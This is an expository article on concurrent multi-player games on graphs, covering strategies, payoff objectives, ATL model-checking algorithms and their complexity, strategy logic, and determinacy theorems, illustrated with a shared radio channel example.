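# Concurrent games on graphs: simultaneous moves, many players and payoffs over infinite plays

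## The model: vertices, simultaneous actions, plays and payoffs

A concurrent game on a graph models several players who act simultaneously in an infinite series of rounds. A token lies on a vertex of a directed graph. In each round, every player chooses an action without knowing the others' choices, and the combination of actions moves the token to its next vertex. The infinite sequence of vertices that the token visits determines who wins, or how much each player earns.

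Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar concurrent game. In a survey of logics for reasoning about games, Laroussinie draws it as a graph with three vertices, one where the game is still undecided and one for each player's victory. If both players choose the same action, the token stays where it is.

Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s, usually with an element of chance. According to the textbook *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023), computer scientists came to infinite games on graphs through the study of automata and logic, and later applied them to program verification and synthesis (the automatic construction of a program from its specification). In these applications, the players are processes, network devices, or a controller and its surroundings, and the games never end because such systems are supposed to keep running.

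In the simplest games on graphs, each vertex belongs to one player, who moves the token alone. Simultaneous choice matters when vertices cannot be assigned to players in advance. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, mention timed games, where the players' choices determine who moves next. Every player picks a delay and an action, and the player with the shortest delay makes the next move.

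### Vertices, actions and the transition table

A game has players 1, …, k, where k ≥ 1, and a finite set V of vertices. At vertex v, player i has a finite, non-empty set Aᵢ(v) of actions. An action tuple (a₁, …, aₖ) contains one action per player. A transition function δ takes a vertex v and an action tuple available there, and returns the next vertex, δ(v, a₁, …, aₖ). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives essentially this definition, and *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) still uses it. Many authors write "state" for vertex and "move vector" or "action profile" for action tuple.

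In one example, three devices share a radio channel. Time is divided into slots, and in each slot every device either sends or waits. A message gets through only if no other device sends in the same slot. The game has five vertices, which record what happened in the previous slot: s1, s2 and s3 if device 1, 2 or 3 sent successfully, "idle" if no device sent, and "collision" if two or more did.

| Actions of devices 1, 2, 3 | Next vertex |
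|---|---|
| send, wait, wait | s1 |
| wait, send, wait | s2 |
| wait, wait, send | s3 |
| wait, wait, wait | idle |
| any of the four tuples with two or three senders | collision |

The eight tuples lead to the same places from every vertex, so the current vertex does not affect what can happen next, but the devices can still base their actions on it. The full transition function has 5 × 8 = 40 entries. Bouyer and colleagues use a richer two-device game of this sort, in which each vertex also records each device's remaining energy and its number of successes so far.

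The full table has one entry for every vertex and every action tuple, and the number of tuples at a vertex is the product of the numbers of actions available to each player. With k devices, the channel game has k + 2 vertices and 2ᵏ tuples at each of them, so the table has 12,288 entries for ten devices and about 23 million for twenty. Alur and colleagues point out that the number of vertices does not limit the number of transitions in a concurrent game, whereas an ordinary graph with n vertices has at most n² edges.

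Bouyer and colleagues show by counting that no notation avoids this growth in general. With n vertices and k players who have m actions each, the table has n·mᵏ entries. Each entry can be any of the n vertices, so there are n to the power n·mᵏ different transition functions. Any encoding of these functions as bit strings needs about n·mᵏ·log₂ n bits for at least one of them. For the five vertices and three devices of the example, this is roughly 93 bits.

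Particular tables can be far more regular than that. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, study an encoding that lists conditions in order, with the first true condition determining the next vertex. For the channel, the next vertex is idle if nobody sends, s1 if only device 1 sends, and so on for each device, and collision otherwise. Twenty devices need 22 such conditions instead of 23 million table entries. Unfolding a list into a full table can take exponential time, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table may be very slow relative to the size of the list. A running time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which size it is measured against. Bouyer and colleagues keep the full table, partly so that their results remain comparable with earlier ones.

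The graph of possible steps does not fully describe a game without the players' actions, as a small example from Alur and colleagues shows. Player 1 controls a bit x, which can switch from false to true once and then stays true. Player 2 controls a bit y and may change it freely at every step. In one version, player 2 picks the new value of y. In the other, player 2 picks a rule that makes the new y depend on the new x, for instance "copy x". Both versions allow the same sequences of vertices, but player 2 can keep the two bits equal forever only in the second, because in the first player 2 would have to guess the new x.

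A turn-based game is the special case in which at most one player has more than one action available at each vertex. Alur and colleagues model a railway crossing this way, with four vertices. The train chooses at two of them, first whether to request entry and later whether to use the permission. The gate controller chooses at the other two, where it decides whether to grant, refuse or delay a request and when to reopen the gate. The channel game becomes turn-based if only device 2 may send at s1, only device 3 at s2, and only device 1 at the remaining vertices. Collisions then cannot happen, and the table needs only ten entries. Avni and Murra use a slightly broader definition, in which a player controls a vertex if that player's action determines the next vertex whatever the others do, even if the others have several actions.

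### Plays, histories and strategies

A play is an infinite sequence v₀ v₁ v₂ … in which some available action tuple leads from each vertex to the next. A history is a finite prefix of a play. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, also include the action tuples in plays and histories. Bouyer and colleagues record only the vertices, so after a collision a device cannot tell which other devices were sending.

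A pure strategy for player i assigns to every history one action available to player i at the history's last vertex. A starting vertex and one pure strategy per player determine exactly one play. Suppose device 1 sends only at s3, idle and collision; device 2 only at s1; and device 3 only at s2. From s1, these strategies produce the rotation s1 s2 s3 s1 s2 s3 …, in which every device succeeds in one slot out of three.

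These strategies are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current vertex. Ummels and Wojtczak call a strategy positional if it is both pure and stationary. Positional strategies cannot produce every play. Suppose the play should repeat the pattern s1 s1 s2 s3 forever. At s1, device 1 must sometimes send again and sometimes let device 2 send, and the current vertex does not determine which. Both devices need to remember whether the token is at s1 for the first or the second time in a row.

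A finite-memory strategy allows this. It has a finite set of memory states, one of them initial, and an update function that computes the next memory state from the current one, the current vertex and the action tuple just played. Its choice of action depends on the current memory state and vertex. Two memory states are enough for the pattern above. General strategies can do more. For example, a device can send only in slots 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No pure finite-memory strategy can do this when the others always wait, because its behaviour would eventually become periodic.

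A randomised strategy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the available actions. The players draw independently, so the probability of an action tuple is the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose each device sends with probability 1/3 in every slot, regardless of the history. Each device is then the only sender with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. The slot stays empty with probability 8/27, and a collision occurs with probability 7/27. No other common probability p does better if the devices ignore the history, because p(1 − p)² is largest at p = 1/3. Each device succeeds in just under 15 per cent of slots, against 33 per cent in the rotation, where all devices can see from the current vertex whose turn it is.

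When players randomise, their strategies determine a probability for every history rather than a single play. These probabilities determine a probability measure on the set of all plays, and a player's payoff is the expected value under that measure.

Transitions can also be random. In a stochastic game, δ(v, a₁, …, aₖ) is a probability distribution over vertices, and the next vertex is drawn from it. A deterministic game is the special case in which every distribution puts all its weight on one vertex. On a noisy channel, for example, a lone message might get through with probability 9/10 and otherwise lead to "collision". If the devices use the finite-memory strategy of counting slots and taking turns, each now succeeds in 3/10 of slots in the long run. When reading results, it helps to distinguish random transitions from randomized strategies, because a theorem about players who may randomize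 need not carry over to pure strategies in a stochastic game, or vice versa.

### Payoff functions

A payoff function gives a player a number for every infinite play. An objective is a set of plays that count as a win, and it can be treated as a payoff function that is 1 on those plays and 0 on all others. For a play ρ = v₀ v₁ v₂ …, let Occ(ρ) be the set of vertices that occur in it and Inf(ρ) the set that occur infinitely often. Let T be a set of vertices, let p assign each vertex a whole-number priority, and let rᵢ assign each vertex a reward for player i. In the channel game, rᵢ is 1 at the success vertex of device i and 0 everywhere else. The last column of the table gives device 1's payoff for the rotation started at s1.

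| Payoff function | Payoff of ρ for player i | Device 1 in the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 1 if Occ(ρ) ∩ T ≠ ∅, else 0 | T = {s1}: 1 |
| Safety | 1 if Occ(ρ) ∩ T = ∅, else 0 | T = {collision}: 1 |
| Büchi | 1 if Inf(ρ) ∩ T ≠ ∅, else 0 | T = {s1}: 1 |
| Co-Büchi | 1 if Inf(ρ) ∩ T = ∅, else 0 | T = {s2}: 0 |
| Parity | 1 if the smallest priority in Inf(ρ) is even, else 0 | p = 1 at collision, 2 at s1, 3 elsewhere: 1 |
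| Discounted sum, 0 < λ < 1 | (1 − λ)·(rᵢ(v₀) + λrᵢ(v₁) + λ²rᵢ(v₂) + …) | λ = 1/2: 4/7 |
| Limit average | lim inf, as n → ∞, of (rᵢ(v₀) + … + rᵢ(vₙ₋₁))/n | 1/3 |
| Terminal reward | rᵢ(v) if ρ enters a vertex v that no action tuple leaves, else 0 | 0 |

The parity objective expresses ranked requirements. With the priorities in the table, device 1 loses if collisions occur infinitely often, because the smallest recurring priority is then 1. If collisions stop, device 1 wins exactly when s1 keeps recurring. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two priorities. Büchi uses 0 on T and 1 elsewhere, and co-Büchi uses 1 on T and 2 elsewhere. Bouyer and colleagues count a play as winning when its smallest recurring priority is even, whereas Avni and Murra require the largest to be odd. Subtracting every priority from a large enough odd number turns the first convention into the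 second.

For the discounted sum, number the steps from 0, so that device i in the rotation collects a reward of 1 at steps i − 1, i + 2, i + 5 and so on. The geometric series gives a payoff of (1 − λ)·λⁱ⁻¹/(1 − λ³) = λⁱ⁻¹/(1 + λ + λ²), where the factor 1 − λ normalises the sum so that a reward of 1 in every slot is worth 1 in total. At λ = 1/2 the three devices get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Device 1 gets the most because it goes first and earlier slots weigh more. This advantage shrinks as λ increases and later rewards count for more. At λ = 0.9 the payoffs are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and as λ approaches 1 all three approach 1/3.

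The limit average is 1/3 for each device, whatever the starting vertex. Ummels and Wojtczak call such a payoff prefix-independent because removing a finite prefix of the play does not change it. Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives are also prefix-independent, but reachability, safety and discounted sums are not. For example, if the rotation starts at s2, the discounted payoffs at λ = 1/2 become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 for devices 1, 2 and 3.

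The definition uses the lower limit because the averages may not converge. Suppose the token stays at s1 for one slot, at s2 for two, at s1 for four, at s2 for eight, and so on, doubling each time. The share of slots that device 1 has won keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3, and so does the share of device 2. The lower limit is 1/3 for both, so the limit averages of the three devices add up to only 2/3, even though every slot carries a successful message.

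Ummels and Wojtczak define terminal-reward games as games in which a play has a nonzero payoff only if it reaches a vertex that the token never leaves. They credit the idea to Everett, who called them recursive games. The channel game has no such vertex, so the table shows 0. It has three if the first device to get a message through keeps the channel for good, because the token then stays at s1, s2 or s3. If all devices start at "idle" and send with probability 1/3, one of them eventually succeeds with probability 1, and by symmetry each has an expected payoff of 1/3. If they all send in every slot, the play stays at "collision" and each gets 0.

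These definitions assign rewards to vertices, but rewards can also depend on actions. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe an n-player game in which the position and the actions jointly determine every player's payoff at each stage. Rewards on vertices can express the same payoffs if the vertices record enough about the actions that led to them. For example, if sending reduces a device's reward by a tenth of a unit, the single vertex "collision" must be split into four, one for each group of devices that can collide, to show which devices were sending.

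Some questions also don't need numerical payoffs. Bouyer and colleagues give each player a preference order over plays, a relation that is reflexive and transitive but may leave two plays incomparable. Any payoff function induces such an order, in which one play is at least as good as another if its payoff is at least as high. But not every preference order comes from a payoff function. Suppose device 1 wants infinitely many successes and also wants collisions to stop at some point. A play that alternates between s1 and collision meets only the first goal, and a play that is idle forever meets only the second. If device 1 prefers one play to another only when it meets all the same goals and more, these two plays are incomparable. If it counts goals, they tie. If the first goal takes precedence, it prefers the alternating play.

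### From Shapley's games to separate payoffs

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the version with random transitions. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley considered two players with opposite interests and required that play end with probability 1, a requirement that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. Stopping is closely related to discounting, because if a game goes on with probability λ after each step, the reward at step t counts only with probability λᵗ, and the expected total is the discounted sum without its normalising factor. According to Ummels and Wojtczak, Fink then extended Shapley's discounted games to players with their own payoffs, and Gillette introduced the limit average.

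In computer science, this line of work starts with *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1997), a conference paper on a logical language for what groups of players can bring about. Its games differed from those in the 2002 article. Laroussinie and colleagues explain that an action was a set of vertices the player would accept next, and that the sets chosen by all players had to share exactly one vertex. The channel game does not fit this format as it stands. A collision can occur whether a given device sends or waits, so the sets for both actions must contain "collision". When device 1 sends alone, the three chosen sets then share both s1 and "collision". Splitting "collision" into the four vertices mentioned above removes the ambiguity. The 2002 article replaced the sets with numbered actions and an explicit transition function, which made such workarounds unnecessary.

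The 2002 definition already allows any number of players k ≥ 1, although Bouyer and colleagues present their own definition as extending it to more than two. The 2002 definition has no payoffs. Its vertices carry labels, and it is used to ask whether a given coalition of players can choose strategies such that every resulting play has a certain property, whatever the remaining players do. Each such question has two sides, the coalition and the remaining players, however many players there are. In the channel game, the three devices together can make s1 recur forever. Devices 1 and 2 cannot do so on their own, because device 3 can send in every slot and turn each of their attempts into a collision.

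Ummels and Wojtczak argue that treating all other components as one hostile coalition is often too pessimistic, since it ignores those components' own objectives. For example, device 3 has little reason to jam the channel forever if its own objective is to get messages through. Their games, like those of Bouyer and colleagues, therefore keep the transition function for k players and give each player a separate payoff or preference. Researchers can then study which combinations of strategies are stable, rather than what a coalition can force. They focus on Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Avni and Murra study both questions for bidding games, where players with limited budgets hold an auction at every step for the right to move the token. Each vertex of the underlying concurrent game records the budgets and the token's position.

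### Kinds of result

Most of the evidence about these games consists of proofs. An algorithm with a correctness proof answers a question for every game in a class, and its running time is an upper bound that a better algorithm may improve. An existence theorem can guarantee a value or an equilibrium without giving a practical way to compute it. A single game, sometimes with only three or four vertices, can refute a general claim, but weaker claims may still hold. For example, a game without a Nash equilibrium may still have strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny amount ε by changing strategy alone. Hardness proofs concern worst cases and usually rest on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, so most games that anyone wants to solve may still be solvable quickly. Undecidability proofs need no such assumption and rule out any algorithm that is correct on the whole class, though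 a narrower class may be easy. Papers differ in what players observe, how they may randomise and how the input is encoded, so some of the most useful results compare definitions and show which theorems hold under each. Software tests are the only experiments in the field, and they measure time and memory only on the games tested.

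## Algorithms for what a coalition can force

Alur and colleagues use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to state questions about what a coalition can force. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a vertex v if the players in the coalition A have strategies, one each, such that every play from v that follows these strategies has the property ψ. The strategies are pure and may depend on the whole history. Because every such play must have the property ψ, the guarantee must hold even if the players outside A coordinate perfectly or happen to guess the coalition's action correctly at every step.

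In ATL, the property ψ is "next p", "always p" or "p until q", where p and q are vertex labels or further ATL formulas. "p until q" requires that q eventually holds and that p holds until then, and "eventually q" is the special case in which p is true everywhere. For example, one formula for the railway crossing nests two guarantees for the controller inside one for the train. Whenever the train is outside the gate, it can force a situation in which it has requested entry and the controller can ensure either that permission eventually comes or that it never does.

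For the empty coalition, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that all plays satisfy ψ, and for the coalition of all players it means that some play does. Older temporal logics could express only these two extremes. For example, an earlier specification of the Gigamax cache protocol excluded deadlock by requiring that, at every point, some continuation of the play eventually lets a processor read and write a memory cell. That continuation might need the help of every other processor. Alur and colleagues instead require that the processor be able to guarantee this access alone.

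### The predecessor operator

The algorithm is based on a one-step operator, Pre_A. For a set X of vertices, Pre_A(X) is the set of vertices at which the players in A have a single joint action that leads into X whatever the other players do.

An algorithm can find the vertices from which A can force a visit to a target set T by starting with Z₀ = T and repeatedly computing Zᵢ₊₁ = T ∪ Pre_A(Zᵢ). The set Zᵢ contains the vertices from which A can force a visit within i steps. These sets only grow, so with n vertices they stop changing after at most n rounds. The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set Z with Z = T ∪ Pre_A(Z). For "p until q", T is the set of vertices where q holds, and each round adds only vertices where p holds.

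The algorithm for safety shrinks a set instead of growing one. To find the vertices from which A can keep the token inside a set S forever, it starts with Y₀ = S and repeats Yᵢ₊₁ = S ∩ Pre_A(Yᵢ). Each round discards the vertices from which A cannot keep the token in S for one step longer. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set Y with Y = S ∩ Pre_A(Y).

As a small example, two devices with limited batteries share a channel. Device 1 needs to get a single message through, and device 2 tries to jam it. At vertex (a, b), device 1 can send a more times and device 2 can send b more times. A device with an empty battery has to wait. If device 1 sends alone, the token moves to "sent" and stays there.

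| Vertex | Both wait | Only device 1 sends | Only device 2 sends | Both send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | sent | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | sent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | sent | – | – |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | sent | – | – |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | – | – | – |

For A = {1} and T = {sent}, the first round adds (2, 0) and (1, 0), where device 2 can no longer interfere. The second adds (2, 1), because if device 1 sends there, the token moves either to "sent" or to (1, 0). The third adds nothing, because at (1, 1) sending could lead to (0, 0) and waiting could leave the token at (1, 1), neither of which is in the set.

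The computation also yields a strategy. Each vertex is added in some round because the coalition has a joint action there that forces the token into the previous round's set. If the coalition always plays that action, the round number falls with every step until the token reaches the target. This strategy depends only on the current vertex, so positional strategies are enough for ATL, even though the definition allows strategies that use the whole history.

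The equation Z = T ∪ Pre₁(Z) has other solutions, for example the set of all vertices except (0, 0). Device 1 can keep the token in that set from (1, 1) by waiting, but if device 2 waits too, the message never gets through. The least solution excludes such endless postponement. In a safety game, postponing defeat forever is a win, so the greatest solution is the right one there.

Now let A = {2}, whose aim is never to reach "sent". The set S contains the five vertices in the table. The first round discards (2, 0) and (1, 0), where device 1 can send unhindered. The second round discards (2, 1) and (1, 1), because device 2 risks "sent" if it waits and may end up at (2, 0) or (1, 0) if it sends. Only (0, 0) remains. So at (1, 1), device 1 cannot force the message through, and device 2 cannot guarantee stopping it.

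### When neither side can force its goal

The outcome at (1, 1) depends on a guess. If device 1's strategy first sends in some slot, device 2 can jam that slot. If device 2's strategy first jams in some slot, device 1 can wait in that slot and send in the next one.

Alur and colleagues show this effect with a one-step game. Two players each pick 0 or 1. Player 1 wins if the numbers match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Neither player can force a win, because each number loses to one of the opponent's choices. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ next "match" and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ next "mismatch" are therefore both false. Laroussinie notes that in rock-paper-scissors, too, no player can force a win in the next round or rule out a loss.

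If a coalition cannot force its goal in the next step, the others have a reply to each of its joint actions that blocks the goal. But the right reply may depend on the joint action, and with simultaneous moves the others have to choose before they see it. In turn-based games they see it before choosing, so either the coalition can force its goal or the others can block it.

This difference affects the safety computation for the game with bits x and y, where player 2 wants to keep y equal to player 1's bit x. The set S consists of the vertices 00 and 11 (x first). If player 2 has to pick the new value of y independently, the players face the matching game again at 00, so the first round of the computation removes that vertex. The vertex 11 stays in the set, because x can no longer change and player 2 can keep y at 1.

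If player 2 can instead choose the rule "copy x", the token moves from 00 only to 00 or 11, and the computation discards nothing. An algorithm that followed only the edges of the graph would treat the two versions alike, but Pre₂ separates them because it depends on who can choose what, and when. Circuit engineers make the same distinction between a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state, and a Mealy machine, which can react to an input within the same step.

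A coalition may also be able to guarantee that one of two properties holds without being able to guarantee either one separately. In the three-device channel game, device 1 can send and thereby guarantee that the next vertex is s1 or "collision", but it cannot guarantee s1 or guarantee "collision". Laroussinie and colleagues found that, for this reason, ATL as Alur and colleagues defined it cannot express that a coalition can force "q releases p". This property requires p to hold up to and including the first vertex where q holds, and forever if there is no such vertex. On a single play, it is equivalent to "always p" or "p until both p and q". The usual translation fails because a coalition may be able to guarantee that one of these two will happen without being able to guarantee either. To show that no other translation works, Laroussinie and colleagues construct, for every length i, two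 vertices that satisfy the same ATL formulas of length up to i, although the coalition can force the release property from only one of them. Adding "release" to the language makes the property expressible without increasing the complexity, since it only requires another greatest fixed point, Y = p ∩ (q ∪ Pre_A(Y)).

### What the computation costs

A direct implementation of the iteration may scan the whole transition table in every round. Alur and colleagues avoid this by converting the game into a turn-based one, with an added vertex for every joint action of the coalition. The coalition first moves to one of these vertices, and the other players then choose among the successors that the joint action allows. If the table has m entries, the new game has a number of vertices and edges proportional to m. An algorithm can keep a counter at each added vertex for the successors that are not yet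 in the winning set. When the counter reaches zero, the joint action guarantees that the next vertex is in the winning set. Each edge lowers a counter at most once, so the total running time is proportional to m.

This conversion lets the others see the coalition's action before they reply. That doesn't change what the coalition can force, because its guarantee must hold against every reply anyway. But a win for the others in the converted game does not imply that they can win the original. In the matching game, for example, whoever moves second wins the turn-based version.

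For a formula of length ℓ, the algorithm evaluates the subformulas from the inside out, which takes O(m·ℓ) steps in total. Richer questions cost more:

| Question | Running time | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | O(m·ℓ) | PTIME-complete |
| ATL with w weak fairness constraints | O(m²·w³·ℓ) | PTIME-complete |
| ATL with w strong fairness constraints | m^O(w)·ℓ | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL* | m^(2^O(ℓ)) | 2EXPTIME-complete |

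PTIME contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory, and 2EXPTIME those solvable in doubly exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Model checking ATL is PTIME-complete, even for a fixed formula on turn-based games.

Fairness constraints exclude plays in which a player neglects some option forever. At the railway crossing, the train cannot force its way through the gate, because the controller can refuse every request. Strong fairness requires that if the controller infinitely often has the chance to grant permission, it grants permission infinitely often. The train can then get in by asking repeatedly. Weak fairness requires a grant only if, from some point on, the controller has the chance at every step. The controller can therefore still refuse every request,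 because each refusal sends the train back to a vertex where there is no request to grant. Strong fairness makes the general problem harder, but the running time is still polynomial for a fixed number of strong fairness constraints.

ATL* removes the restriction to three forms of property and allows any combination of temporal conditions after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, such as "s1 recurs forever" or "only finitely many requests occur, or infinitely many grants". To solve such questions, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, translate the property into a deterministic parity automaton, which reads the play vertex by vertex and assigns a priority to each step. The priorities that recur forever determine whether the play has the property. Running the automaton alongside the game, with the coalition moving before the others, produces a turn-based parity game. The coalition's strategy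 may now need memory, for example to visit both p and q, and the automaton's state supplies it.

The double exponential comes from the automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For formulas of bounded length, ATL* can be checked in polynomial time in the size of the game. Alur and colleagues prove the lower bound by expressing program synthesis as an ATL* question on a game of fixed size. Program synthesis, which asks whether any program can meet a given temporal specification, is 2EXPTIME-hard. With only one player, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, according to *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023).

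All these bounds assume that every player sees the current vertex. For coalitions whose members see only parts of it, the ATL question is undecidable.

### What the size of the input hides

These algorithms give exact answers. A positive answer comes with a strategy that works on every play of the model. If the answer is negative, no pure strategy works, however much memory it uses, although a randomised strategy may still succeed with high probability. However, the running times are stated in terms of the size of the full transition table, and hardly anyone would write out that table for a large system.

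Laroussinie and colleagues showed how much harder one predecessor step becomes when the table is written as an ordered list of conditions. With the full table, the step is very easy and lies in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. With a list of conditions, it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether some setting of the variables X makes a logical formula true for every setting of the variables Y.

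The hardness proof uses a game with three vertices. At the first, a coalition of n players chooses the n bits of X while n opponents choose the n bits of Y. A two-line list sends the game to the second vertex if φ is true and to the third otherwise. The coalition can force the second vertex exactly if some choice of X makes φ true whatever Y is. For n = 20, the full table at the first vertex would have 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion, and an algorithm that is linear in the table would have to go through all of them.

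Checking a complete ATL formula takes polynomially many predecessor steps, and the result of one step may be negated before it enters the next. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that this makes the whole problem Δ₃ᴾ-complete, where Δ₃ᴾ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for Σ₂ᴾ problems. Their result corrected an earlier claim by Jamroga and Dix that the problem was Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The earlier algorithm treated a coalition's inability to force a property as the opponents' ability to force its negation, an inference that fails in the matching game.

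| How the input describes the transitions | One predecessor step | ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | in AC⁰ | PTIME-complete |
| For each action, the set of next vertices it accepts | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Ordered list of conditions | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |

The second row is the format of the 1997 conference paper. Converting a full table into a list of conditions takes linear time. Laroussinie and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method exists for the reverse conversion unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. For ATL*, however, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in all three formats.

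The number of vertices can itself be exponential in the size of the game's description. A program with 30 Boolean variables can have more than a billion states, each of them a vertex. Alur and colleagues note that when the input uses Boolean variables, a single predecessor step may require PSPACE or even NEXPTIME (nondeterministic exponential time) with only two players. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) reports, from earlier work, that ATL becomes an EXPTIME problem for models written in reactive modules, a programming notation.

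An encoding can also be designed to speed up the predecessor step. In *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) store, for every vertex and coalition, the sets of vertices into which the coalition can force the next step. In the channel game, device 1 can force {s1, collision} by sending and {s2, s3, idle, collision} by waiting. To decide whether a vertex belongs to Pre₁(X), the algorithm only checks whether one of device 1's stored sets for that vertex lies inside X. Building the sets from a table takes much the same work as evaluating the predecessor operator directly, but it happens only once. This helps most with formulas that nest least and greatest fixed points inside each other, because the algorithm then revisits the same vertices many times.

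### Keeping strategies fixed

A formula can contain several coalitions, but each operator sets one coalition against all the other players. If ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ occurs inside ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the players in A are no longer bound by their strategies for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ when ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ is evaluated.

Laroussinie illustrates the problem with a server and n clients. The server should have one strategy under which each client, acting on its own, can get its requests granted. Placing ⟨⟨client i⟩⟩ inside ⟨⟨server⟩⟩ is too demanding, because the inner operator drops the server's strategy, so the client must succeed even against a hostile server. Using ⟨⟨server, client i⟩⟩ instead allows the server a different strategy for each client. A single coalition of the server and all clients would assume that the clients cooperate. Laroussinie solves this with an operator that selects new strategies while keeping those already chosen in force.

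Strategy logic goes further by giving strategies names. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) developed it for concurrent games with many players. A formula can introduce a strategy x with "there is" or "for all" and then assign it to one or more players, so the logic can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Let ψᵢ be the goal of player i. The formula is true when there are strategies x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every i, if player i could achieve ψᵢ by switching to some strategy y while the others keep theirs, then player i already achieves ψᵢ with xᵢ.

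Suppose each of the three devices on the channel aims to succeed infinitely often. The rotation satisfies the formula because every device reaches its goal. The strategies in which all three send in every slot also satisfy it. No device ever succeeds then, but none can change this alone, since the other two keep colliding. ATL* cannot express the condition because it cannot hold the other players' strategies fixed while one player tries alternatives.

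Checking a fixed strategy logic formula takes time polynomial in the size of the game. In the length of the formula, the running time is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. It grows with the number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". Mogavero and colleagues trace the difficulty to what a strategy may depend on. In the full logic, the right choice of one strategy can depend on what another strategy would do after histories that never occur. They also identify a fragment in which each formula expresses one goal at a time, and the choice of a strategy depends only on what the other strategies do along the history actually played. This fragment contains ATL*, and checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL* itself. The equilibrium formula lies outside the fragment because it compares several plays at once.

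Other extensions keep the two-sided form but allow richer properties. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), for example, adds limit averages to ATL, so that a coalition's guarantee can concern its long-run average payoff.

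## Existence theorems for two opposed sides

At vertex (1, 1) of the battery game, neither device can force its goal. Some existence theorems rule out this situation by restricting the game. Others apply to almost any game if both sides can randomise, but they establish a number, called the value, instead of a winner.

### Determinacy in pure strategies

In a turn-based game, each side can block whatever the other cannot force in the next step. With a reachability objective, if the token starts at a vertex from which player 1 cannot force a visit to the target, player 2 can therefore keep it among such vertices forever, so one side always has a winning strategy.

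Martin proved in 1975 that turn-based games are determined for every Borel objective. An objective is Borel if it can be built by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, starting from sets of the form "all plays that begin with history h". Reachability is a union of such sets. A Büchi objective requires a visit to T after step n for every n, so it is a countable intersection of unions. All the win-or-lose objectives defined earlier are Borel. Martin's proof converts the game into one on a much larger tree, where finitely many moves settle every play.

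The one-step matching game shows that the theorem fails for concurrent games. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, trace the failure to individual vertices. They describe each vertex by a table with player 1's actions as rows, player 2's actions as columns and the next vertices as entries. A table is determined if, for every way of marking each next vertex as good for one player or the other, some row contains only vertices good for player 1 or some column contains only vertices good for player 2. If the tables at all vertices are determined, the whole game is determined for every Borel objective.

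A vertex where only one player has a choice always passes this test. Vertex (1, 1) of the battery game fails it. If "sent" and (1, 0) are good for device 1 and the other two outcomes are good for device 2, the table becomes the matching game. The following table passes, although neither player controls the next vertex:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x | x | z |
| a₂ | x | y | y |
| a₃ | z | y | z |

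Each player can rule out any one of the three vertices. If at least two of the vertices are good for player 1, some row contains only vertices that are good for player 1. Otherwise, at least two are good for player 2, and some column contains only vertices that are good for player 2.

Bordais and colleagues prove the theorem by converting the concurrent game into a turn-based one in which player 1 moves first at every vertex, the same kind of conversion the ATL algorithm uses. Martin's theorem gives one side a winning strategy in the converted game. If that side is player 1, the strategy also wins the original game.

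If player 2 wins the turn-based version, the winning strategy may need a different reply to each row. In the table above, suppose player 2 answers a₁ and a₂ by moving to x, and a₃ by moving to y. Let R = {x, y} be the set of vertices these replies lead to. No row avoids R, so some column must lie entirely in R because the table is determined, and b₂ is such a column. Player 2 can play b₂ without seeing player 1's action and reach only vertices that the winning strategy could have reached. The same step works after every history, so player 2 wins the concurrent game too.

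The condition cannot be relaxed to allow any table that fails the test. For any such table, and any Borel objective that some plays meet and others do not, Bordais and colleagues construct a game in which neither side can force a win and this is the only faulty table. A game with a faulty table may still be determined. In the battery game, for instance, the table at (2, 1) has the same fault as the one at (1, 1), but device 1 can force a win from (2, 1) by sending.

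The result also extends to finite games with random transitions and parity objectives. If all tables are determined, both players have positional strategies that are optimal for their probability of winning. Bordais and colleagues conclude that the structure of the simultaneous choice, more than chance, prevents optimal strategies from existing.

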